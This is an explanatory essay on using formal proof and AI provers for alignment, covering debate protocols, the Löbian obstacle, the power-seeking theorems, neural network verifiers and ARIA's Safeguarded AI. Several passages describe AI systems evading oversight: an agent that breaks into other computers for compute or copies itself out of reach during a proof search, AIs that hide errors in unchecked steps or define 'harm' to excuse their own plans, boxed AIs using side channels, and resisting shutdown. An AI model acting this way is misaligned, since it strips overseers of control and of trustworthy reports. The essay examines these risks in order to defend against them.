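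Here people choose the theorems and judge their relevance, so they have to trust only the checker and their own definitions. That changes if the machine also suggests what to prove, as *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* proposes. People would type in definitions, starting from set theory, and a model would learn by trying to prove or disprove random statements. Since programs are mathematical objects, the model could then look for short programs that solve a toy problem and have many interesting provable properties. Filters would discard theorems that are true of trivial programs, have very short proofs or are easy for a copy of the model a tenth of the size. People would read the remaining theorems, hoping for insights into AI design, and would keep no software that could run the programs.

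Bob objects to this idea when Alice raises it. A machine that proposes an AI design along with a theorem about it has many more ways to influence what people build. Even if the theorem is true, the design may contain a trap that the theorem doesn't cover. The proposal's answer is that a model trained only on logic would know little about people and have no reason to deceive them. That is plausible for a small specialised prover, but it doesn't apply to a general model such as the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which has learned from a great deal of human writing. With such a model, experts would have to read every suggested design as critically as if an opponent had written it.

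*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a mathematical AI is used to earn more than $100 billion, for example in finance or materials science, and the money funds an international organisation that finds dangerous AI research and gets it stopped. The AI might also help by breaking encryption and finding unknown security flaws. A commenter replied that these are really two plans, making a lot of money and using it to save the world, and that plenty of clever people already work on the first. The proofs don't directly help with the second. A theorem about share prices also holds only in a mathematical model of the market, so someone has to judge whether the model is any good. A correct proof can also be dangerous, because a proof that some input breaks a program normally contains that input.

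### Checking software and steps in an argument

Theorems about critical software are much easier to choose. An engineer who writes a compression library already knows that unpacking a packed file should return the original. The one-bit oracle would also lose less of its value here, because the engineer has the program and mainly wants to know whether it is correct. After a successful check, people still have to trust the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

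*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) suggests using mathematical oracles to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. This could make the software around an AI, such as the sandbox that confines it, more secure. But a proof that a program can't write outside its own folder doesn't show that it can't send the folder's contents over a network. A security expert has to notice that the theorem omits this. Proving that the AI itself will behave well is much harder than proving things about the sandbox.

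Sarma and Hay present their work as a set of achievable projects, not a bold new agenda. They focus on computer algebra systems, programs such as Maple that solve equations and calculate integrals, which they treat as primitive oracles. These programs make mistakes that no proof assistant would accept. A typical one involves this formula:

```
∫ xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)
```

If someone substitutes n = −1 after the program has found the formula, the result divides by zero, although the correct integral is ln(x) for positive x. Still, the two kinds of program can do more together. For example, Isabelle and Maple together proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither could do alone. Isabelle set up the induction, and Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵.

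When a proof assistant accepts Maple's results without checking them, Maple is the less reliable part of the system. Sarma and Hay suggest marking the steps that depend on it and giving each a rough level of confidence. The same approach could help people with long arguments about AI that mix mathematical and non-mathematical steps. But such an argument could still fail at its unchecked steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, a kernel verifies 990 of them, and each of the other ten independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that the whole argument is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If an untrusted AI wrote the argument, it could put its errors in those ten steps, and 95 per cent would be too high an estimate for each.

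### Supervising stronger systems

In 2026, Miranda argued for formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. He was worried that in his own laboratory, AI models write faster than anyone can read. Colleagues had seen students who were sure they had found something but could neither explain it nor catch its errors. With a formal proof, the students would have to understand only the question. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, Miranda said he didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on it, and took this as a sign that informal expert review will not keep up.

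This works well for questions that are already mathematical. Miranda expects it to go much further, because he thinks mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. Even if he is right, supervisors would still need usable definitions of things like harm, consent and manipulation. He accepts that people may not be able to delegate deciding what to ask. An AI that defined "harm" for its supervisors could choose a definition under which its own plans count as harmless.

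*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring even an inscrutable AI to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. People could check the proofs whether or not the AI shared their goals. Suppose an AI recommends a schedule for opening the gates of a dam and proves that the reservoir won't overflow as long as no more than 500 cubic metres flow in each second. The kernel can check the reasoning, but not whether a storm will bring 700 cubic metres a second or whether the gates will open when they should. A hydrologist has to set the limit, ideally before the AI starts looking for a proof.

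### What happens during the search

All of these uses rely on the output being trustworthy, but the system that produces it may not be. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* discusses the idea of asking a possibly hostile AI called Hal to design a certifiably friendly one. Even if no person has to read Hal's output, Hal must run on a computer, which gives off heat and radio waves that a superintelligence might find a way to exploit.

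An AI agent with tools has more ordinary ways to do harm. While looking for a proof, it might write and run programs, start other agents and use the internet. It could break into another company's computers to get more processing power, or copy itself somewhere its owners can't reach. Afterwards it could submit the same proof as an agent that had done nothing wrong, and the kernel would accept it.

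People need other measures to control the search: a sandbox with no network connection, limits on computing power, and logs that the AI can't edit. These are no more reliable than ordinary computer security. They are easier to apply to proof search than to most work, because proof search needs little beyond a library, a checker and a lot of computing time. A prover can work offline, unlike a customer-service agent, which would be useless without access to customers. This advantage shrinks as a prover depends more on current papers or outside software.

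Yudkowsky hoped that a prover might not need to be much of an agent. It could combine an enormous number of shallow patterns with a deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as people do. AlphaProof, which suggests tactics inside a fixed search, is fairly close to this. But a general-purpose model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. These systems can also plan and write software. Yudkowsky also cautioned that people use much the same reasoning in mathematics as in making tools and manipulating one another, and that he wouldn't know how to build even a theorem-proving AI "without killing everybody".

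The strongest prover may therefore be a system that can do much more than prove theorems. Sarma and Hay add that a flaw in a mathematical component might do little harm on its own but give a larger AI system something to exploit. In Alice's design, thermite destroys the verifier after it gives its answer, which would be too late if the AI had already found another way out during the search.

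## Which alignment problems can be stated as theorems?

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, includes some questions that a prover could settle today and others that nobody knows how to write down mathematically. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples | What a proof could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Already mathematical | Can an agent prove that a successor with the same axioms is safe? How many human judgements does a debate between two AIs need? | The whole question |
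| Mathematical once someone chooses a model | Will an AI resist shutdown? Will it use the same concepts as people? | What happens in the model |
| Not mathematical at present | What do people value? What will a trained system do in new conditions? | Isolated steps at most |

Programs, games and systems of axioms have exact definitions, so questions about them are already mathematical. For example, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* uses game theory and complexity theory to study how much information agents must exchange before they converge, a question whose answer doesn't depend on any facts about the world.

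Whether an AI will resist shutdown becomes a mathematical question only once someone chooses a model of the AI and its surroundings. If they model the AI as a program that maximises a known reward in a small artificial world, the question has an exact answer. A person then has to judge whether a real system is enough like that program for the answer to apply.

Nobody has a definition of human values that could be put into a theorem. A trained network is a well-defined mathematical object, but the conditions it will meet and the behaviour that would count as harmful are not well defined. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. Much alignment work is fuzzy because researchers can't safely give an AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does.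 They have to test something else, such as honesty in invented scenarios, and judge what the results imply.

They also have to combine results that share assumptions, which means judging how much the tests overlap. Tests that miss the same problems add little to one another, and the same is true of proof checkers and translators.

People can often study such questions well without proofs. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

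### The debate theorem

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that one version of this idea requires very little work from the judge.

The example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some of the review's many steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The theorem represents this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability.

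If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate would be simple. Debater A writes out every step of the review, debater B names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that one. Real people disagree, so A has to give probabilities, and errors too small to notice at any single step could add up over a long procedure. The full protocol deals with this:

1. At each step, A states the probability that the result is yes, given the earlier results. For "does this study have a clear flaw?", A might give 3/4.
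2. A and B jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each side gets its contribution from a separate copy of its opponent, so neither can bias the draw.
3. The result of the step is yes if the number is no higher than A's probability.
4. B can stop the debate at any step and dispute A's probability. The judge then puts that one question to people many times. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to A's figure, and otherwise B wins.
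5. If B never objects, the last result is the verdict.

The theorem needs a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in human opinion. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz if replacing the oracle O with any other oracle O′ changes its output by a limited amount:

```
| P(M outputs yes with O) − P(M outputs yes with O′) |
    <  K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)
```

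Suppose M's output depends on 100 questions that everyone answers yes, and M outputs yes only if all the answers are yes. If the chance of a yes drops to 99.9 per cent on each question, M outputs yes only about 90 per cent of the time, so K is about 100. If M instead outputs the majority answer to 101 questions, each answered yes 90 per cent of the time, K is only about 2.

Now suppose that M takes T steps, is K-Lipschitz, and gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The theorem guarantees that:

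- If the right answer is yes, an honest A gets that verdict with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does.
- If the right answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability of a yes at or below 2/5, whatever A does.
- The honest debater's computing time grows roughly in proportion to K² × T × log T, and the number of human judgements in proportion to K².

A majority vote over 101 debates would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 60 to about 98 per cent. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, so a procedure with a trillion steps needs no more judgements than one with a thousand. But with the constants in the paper, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, so a practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

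This approach requires the debaters to compete. Theorems from the 1990s show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single, much more powerful prover, but they apply to tasks with precise mathematical definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems become false when the computation queries a black box such as human judgement.

The theorem also has a Lean proof. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the protocol's correctness, measures time only by the number of oracle queries, and leaves out memory use. It differs from the paper in some constants and in its definition of K-Lipschitz, which makes the result slightly stronger. According to the paper, readers should trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper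 "just a baby step".

The theorem holds for any oracle, so Lean's kernel can check this proof without any information about people. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, debate will efficiently reproduce that preference.

### What debate leaves to experiment

The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but training may not find it. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and that someone could write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, which for a large piece of software would mean documenting why every line works.

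Recursive debate avoids writing everything out. A splits a claim into parts, B picks the part that seems wrong, and they repeat this until the judge can decide. Its weakness is that an argument can be obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it has a flaw but neither can find it. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), A claims that a number x is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. A divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can tell from a quick test that x isn't prime, but would have to factor x to show which interval is wrong, and nobody knows how to do that fast enough.

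In their new protocol, B estimates the probability that each part is true, instead of having to find the flaw. A has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which, B can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. A then probably picks a true part, where B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A hides the flaw again in the next round, B's error shrinks to about 1 point. A's reward is proportional to the error, so A gains almost nothing from hiding flaws.

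The drawback is that an honest A must have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. With five rounds of ten parts each, challenging parts at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, useful feedback takes on the order of a thousand debates.

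This benefit does not extend to mathematical proofs. If all ten steps have to hold, ρ is 10, which is no better than challenging at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest.

The theorem shows that if A lies, B has a good strategy that needs only a limited multiple of A's computation. That multiple includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts, so with ten parts the factor is about a billion. The method for constructing B's strategy also can't run in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step. Experiments are needed to learn whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

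In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether such arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because the honest arguments in them are unstable too. Jacob Pfau, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, thought the result should change many people's minds, because the protocol at least stops dishonest arguments from winning. Irving agreed with Barnes that the field needs more experiments with human judges. Such experiments could show how often people have stable arguments for true claims, which no theorem about the protocol can establish.

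*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and extends that approach to computations that consult an oracle. The paper's stated motive is that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from its axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, it would have to prove:

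```
if T proves that action a is safe, then a is safe      (for every a)
```

Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out. It shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. If T proved the line above for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only an even weaker one.

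Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate.

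Let φ be the claim that both programs cooperate. If T proves φ, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This establishes "if T proves φ, then φ", and φ follows by Löb's theorem. The two programs don't need identical code, and FairBot still defects against a program that always defects. A group that included Yudkowsky and Christiano published this result in 2014, and Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

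Both results are fully mathematical and would suit a machine prover. Their practical importance is less clear. AI companies don't approve new models by proving them safe, and nobody can read a neural network's code well enough to prove that it will cooperate.

### Reasoning short of proof

Most reasoning, even about mathematics, deals with claims that nobody has proved. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to say it has a 10 per cent chance of being 7. Ordinary probability theory can't justify this estimate, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

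In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard called logical induction. It treats the probability of each statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices meet the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that any algorithm meeting it has many good properties, such as coming to trust its own future beliefs. This softens the Löbian obstacle because the algorithm can be confident in its later beliefs without proving that they are reliable. The algorithm is far too slow to use. Much of the achievement was the definition, because earlier researchers had struggled to find one that an algorithm could satisfy.

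The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is looking for formal rules for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A proof that a large network never does something catastrophic might be impossibly long, and testing could miss rare cases. A heuristic argument would estimate how often the network does something catastrophic by analysing how the network works. In the simplest version, if two events each have a 1 per cent chance and nobody has found a connection between them, the estimate for both happening is 0.01 per cent. Someone who finds a connection can revise the estimate.

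Nobody has yet defined heuristic arguments in general, but the search for a definition has produced some exact conjectures. One concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits. A circuit is called special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that a random circuit is special is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. The conjecture is that a single fast program can check a short explanation of why each special circuit is special, and that it rejects every proposed explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

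A prover could work on this conjecture without knowing anything about AI. But a proof wouldn't show whether people could find useful explanations of trained networks, which aren't random circuits.

### The power-seeking theorems

A hypothetical robot can either shut down or enter a hall with three doors. Shutdown and the three doors lead to four different rewards, which can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these arrangements, and one of the doors does in the other 18. The best plan avoids shutdown in three quarters of the arrangements because staying on leaves more options.

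Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in a 2021 paper that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Many people cited the paper as mathematical support for the worry that advanced AI would seek power.

Critics dispute the theorems' relevance to trained systems, not their proofs. The theorems give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, whereas developers choose particular rewards. They also describe optimal agents, but training strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, which need not produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner himself now makes these objections and has criticised the use of his theorems as evidence about trained AI.

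In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that don't behave optimally, as long as changing some parameter can easily redirect them to different goals. This brings the theorems closer to real systems. Someone who thinks trained networks can easily be redirected in this way can take the theorems as a reason for concern, but has to support that premise with experiments. A Lean proof of every theorem in both papers would not affect the disagreement over whether the premise is true.

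### A proof with AI help

David Lorell and John Wentworth thought they had proved a theorem, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell describes how he experimented with AI models for about a month in 2026 and ended up with a Lean proof of the theorem.

The theorem is about natural latents, which are summaries of what two sets of observations, X and Y, have in common. A perfect one accounts for every connection between X and Y, and someone could work it out from either alone. The hope is that people and AIs will arrive at the same summaries, which would make it easier to find human concepts inside an AI. Some summaries involve randomness, while a deterministic one is a fixed function of the observations. The theorem is that requiring a deterministic summary makes the error at most C times as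 large:

```
min over Γ of [ I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ]
    ≤  C × min over V of [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]
```

V can be any summary, but Γ must be deterministic. The first term on each side measures the connection between X and Y that the summary does not explain. The other terms measure how far X or Y alone falls short of determining the summary. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, and others used AI to lower it to 698, then 96, then below 7. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but a later computation, done outside Lean, put it above 2.

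People still had to check that the Lean statement was the right one. One commenter, who had already formalized the conjecture by hand, connected Lorell's proof to his own version and ran Comparator, so he didn't need to trust any AI output. Another extended the theorem to any number of observations with help from GPT-5.6, read the definitions and was happy with them. He then noticed that his result covered only summaries recoverable from all but one of the observations, when he had meant summaries recoverable from any single observation. The proof was valid, and he later added the case he wanted.

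The same commenter disliked the way the theorem adds the errors together. He wanted the deterministic summary to explain the connection between X and Y at least as well as the random one does, while the other errors could grow by at most a fixed factor. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a slightly unreliable copy of it. The random summary reveals X with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise reveals nothing. In any deterministic summary that explains at least as much of the connection, the other errors are 100 times as large. Lowering the probability makes this ratio as large as one likes, so no fixed factor is enough.

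AI therefore helped choose the statement as well as prove it. But people had to decide that they wanted a different statement, and to judge whether the theorem matters. The commenter who asked for the change doesn't think the problem is particularly important for the wider research programme. Lorell hopes that a simpler proof will reveal more, and admits he hasn't gone through the current one carefully.

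AI help also didn't guarantee success. Another researcher prompted Claude Fable for about two weeks and got a claimed proof, then spent another week trying to get the model to formalize it. He gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times.

### How much of the work is proving?

For natural latents, the researchers had a clear conjecture and knew why they wanted to prove it, but they had not managed to. In the power-seeking case, better proofs would hardly help, because the dispute is about whether the definitions describe real systems.

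The work on prover-estimator debate falls between these cases. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other parts of the argument. The corrected definition uses each part's probability separately. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. Irving also thanks Lean for exposing gaps in his understanding of earlier versions of the proof. In work like this, people discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it, so the time spent on proofs can't be neatly separated from the time spent on definitions.

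Irving now leads Resolution, a non-profit that aims to automate much of alignment theory. Its founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are certainly worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove. They also expect their proofs to be about simplified models, so even a formal proof would need experimental support. But they think theory is easier to automate safely than purely experimental work, because a proof helps rule out false progress. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that current models can make nontrivial theoretical progress.

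Even people at Resolution differ on how much this will help. Its agent foundations team, which studies the theory of idealised agents, joined partly to use AI in its research. But in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one member says it isn't clear how much AI will speed the work up. The team's subjects include concepts, trust and legitimacy, where much of the difficulty is deciding what the words should mean.

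Existing libraries offer limited help with such definitions. The pseudonymous lunatic at large reports in *lunatic at large's shortform* that Mathlib contains almost no game theory, and urges people to write formal statements of alignment questions for AI provers to work on. For FairBot or debate, that means defining programs, players and payoffs in Lean, which a competent person could do from the published papers.

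## Can safety claims about real AI systems be proved?

A trained neural network is a long formula whose numbers are all known, so some claims about it are ordinary mathematics. For example, a program can prove that a network's output stays below a limit for every input in a certain range. Whether an AI system will harm people also depends on the world it acts in, which nobody has written down as a formula.

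### A network with two neurons

Here is a very small network. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1, such as a sensor reading:

```
a = max(0, 2x − 1)
b = max(0, x)
output = a − b
```

Neurons a and b use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

Interval bounds cover every value of x at once by following ranges through the network. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so a is between 0 and 1. So is b. The output is largest when a is 1 and b is 0, so it is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak, because a and b never take those values together. When a is 1, x must be 1, so b is also 1.

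One remedy is to split the range. If x is at most 0.5, then a is 0 and the output is at most 0. If x is at least 0.5, then a is at most 1 and b is at least 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. These two cases prove the claim. Another remedy is to write the bounds in terms of x. Over the whole range, a is at most x and b equals x, so the output is at most x − x = 0, which is the exact maximum.

The leading verifiers bound each neuron's output with straight lines and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

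### What verifiers can attempt

An annual competition shows which problems the field considers worth attempting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. These are some of the problems:

| Network | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute |
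|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone remains stable in a certain region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing certain pixels slightly, from one to all of them, does not change the label |

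A problem can be included in the competition even if no tool can solve it within its time limit. Size is only part of the difficulty. The claims about the drone and the aircraft cover a whole range of situations, while each claim about an image classifier covers small changes to one picture, so a proof for one photograph of a dog doesn't apply to the next.

VGG16 was also the largest network a year earlier, in the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof's network has about 22 times as many parameters as VGG16. Language models are transformers, which are especially hard to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers each and label about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

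Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this often makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks labels 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly, and is provably right on 66 per cent if every pixel can change by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57 per cent correctly and is provably right on 35 per cent. Even with such networks, the tool that won the competition failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

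The problem closest to a chatbot shows how much a formal claim can leave out. The goal is for a chatbot to recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model turns example questions and generated variations of them into lists of 30 numbers, one list per sentence. The verifier has to show that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label to every point in the boxes around these lists. The proof does not cover the language model or any phrasing of the question that falls outside the boxes.

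The results also need more trust than a Lean proof does. If a tool reports that a claim is false, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can test. If it reports that a claim is true, the organisers accept this unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The competition does not ask for a proof that a small independent program could check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months, so relying on vibecheck's reports that claims are true means trusting a large program written mostly by an AI. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch unsound tools, but these tests can miss bugs.

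### Short proofs from understanding

A verifier that treats a network only as a collection of neurons ignores whatever method the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out how a network solves its task, then used that understanding to write shorter proofs about its performance. They studied 151 small, single-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

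The theorems have this form:

```
average score over all inputs  ≥  b
```

Here the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program calculates a valid b whatever the network's weights. The second is a run of that program on a particular network, which gives b for that network.

The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but would be impractical for a larger task. To do better, Gross and colleagues looked inside the networks. Each network gives every number in the input a weight and mostly copies the number with the most weight. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. If the input contains 40 and 30, then 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as 30, so 30 hardly affects the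 output.

The order of the four numbers hardly matters either. A proof can therefore concentrate on inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, and the results for these give a bound for all the other inputs. Further simplifications make the proof shorter still, but weaken the guarantee:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
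|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use inputs with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required and provided more understanding of the network. More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds.

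The main obstacle is noise. After the researchers had explained a network's method, small leftover terms remained with no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume that these terms combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 of them, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. This gap grows as the terms pass through more parts of a network, so the guarantee could be worthless for a large model. The heuristic arguments that the Alignment Research Center is looking for would avoid this by estimating the typical case, but they would not be proofs.

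Gross and colleagues also tested the approach on 604 networks that handle lists of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and recommends it as a way to grade explanations of networks. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor bound, even if it sounds convincing. Grading explanations may be the method's best use for now, because a short list of numbers is much simpler than a conversation, and it would be hard to say how a conversation should be scored.

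### A model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI does in the world. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building provably safe systems from the hardware up. Chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that the program obeys human-written rules. AI tools would also extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

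Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or something weaker, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

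Suppose a hospital lets an AI order a medicine. In the world model, patients use at most 100 doses a day, and an order placed one morning arrives three mornings later. The specification is that the hospital never runs out. It starts with 400 doses, and a simple program keeps the stock plus outstanding orders at 400 or more every morning. Whatever else the AI does, patients can use at most 300 doses before an order arrives, so every day begins with at least 100, enough for that day. The proof relies on the simple program, not on the AI, so it holds however complicated the AI is.

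If the chance that patients will need more than 100 doses is up to 1 in 10,000 on any given day, the guarantee becomes that the chance of running out within a year is at most 365 in 10,000, or about 3.7 per cent. Someone still has to justify the 1 in 10,000 figure, and an epidemic or a lorry drivers' strike could make it badly wrong.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tried to put this framework into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, with a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

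ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected general AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and verification. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, but the projects from the first round continue. One of them is about the supply of medicines, and its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

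Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

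ARIA attributes the change to timing and politics, so the change is not evidence that a gatekeeper is impossible. But the best-known attempt to build one now mostly verifies software, where the world model is much simpler. Ammann also leaves open how much the work depends on AI systems being well behaved. Proofs reduce the need to trust these systems, but people will also use AI to help write the models and specifications.

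### Is there a good enough model of the world?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the real world rarely fits into a set of symbolic rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading supporters of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

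Biology is the clearest case, because a proof that a new molecule can't hurt anyone would need a model of the human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that this kind of proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says biologists don't know the function of about 40 per cent of the RNA, and recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. Society may be even harder to model, because people change their behaviour in response to predictions about it.

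Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and that where possible it should err on the side of caution, as the limit of 100 doses does. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. The hospital's rule for ordering medicine is an example.

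Both replies work well for things people build and can keep simple. Nobody can redesign the immune system or an electorate to make it easier to verify. Caution doesn't help much with the molecule either, since almost no new drug would pass under a model that allows for every unknown effect.

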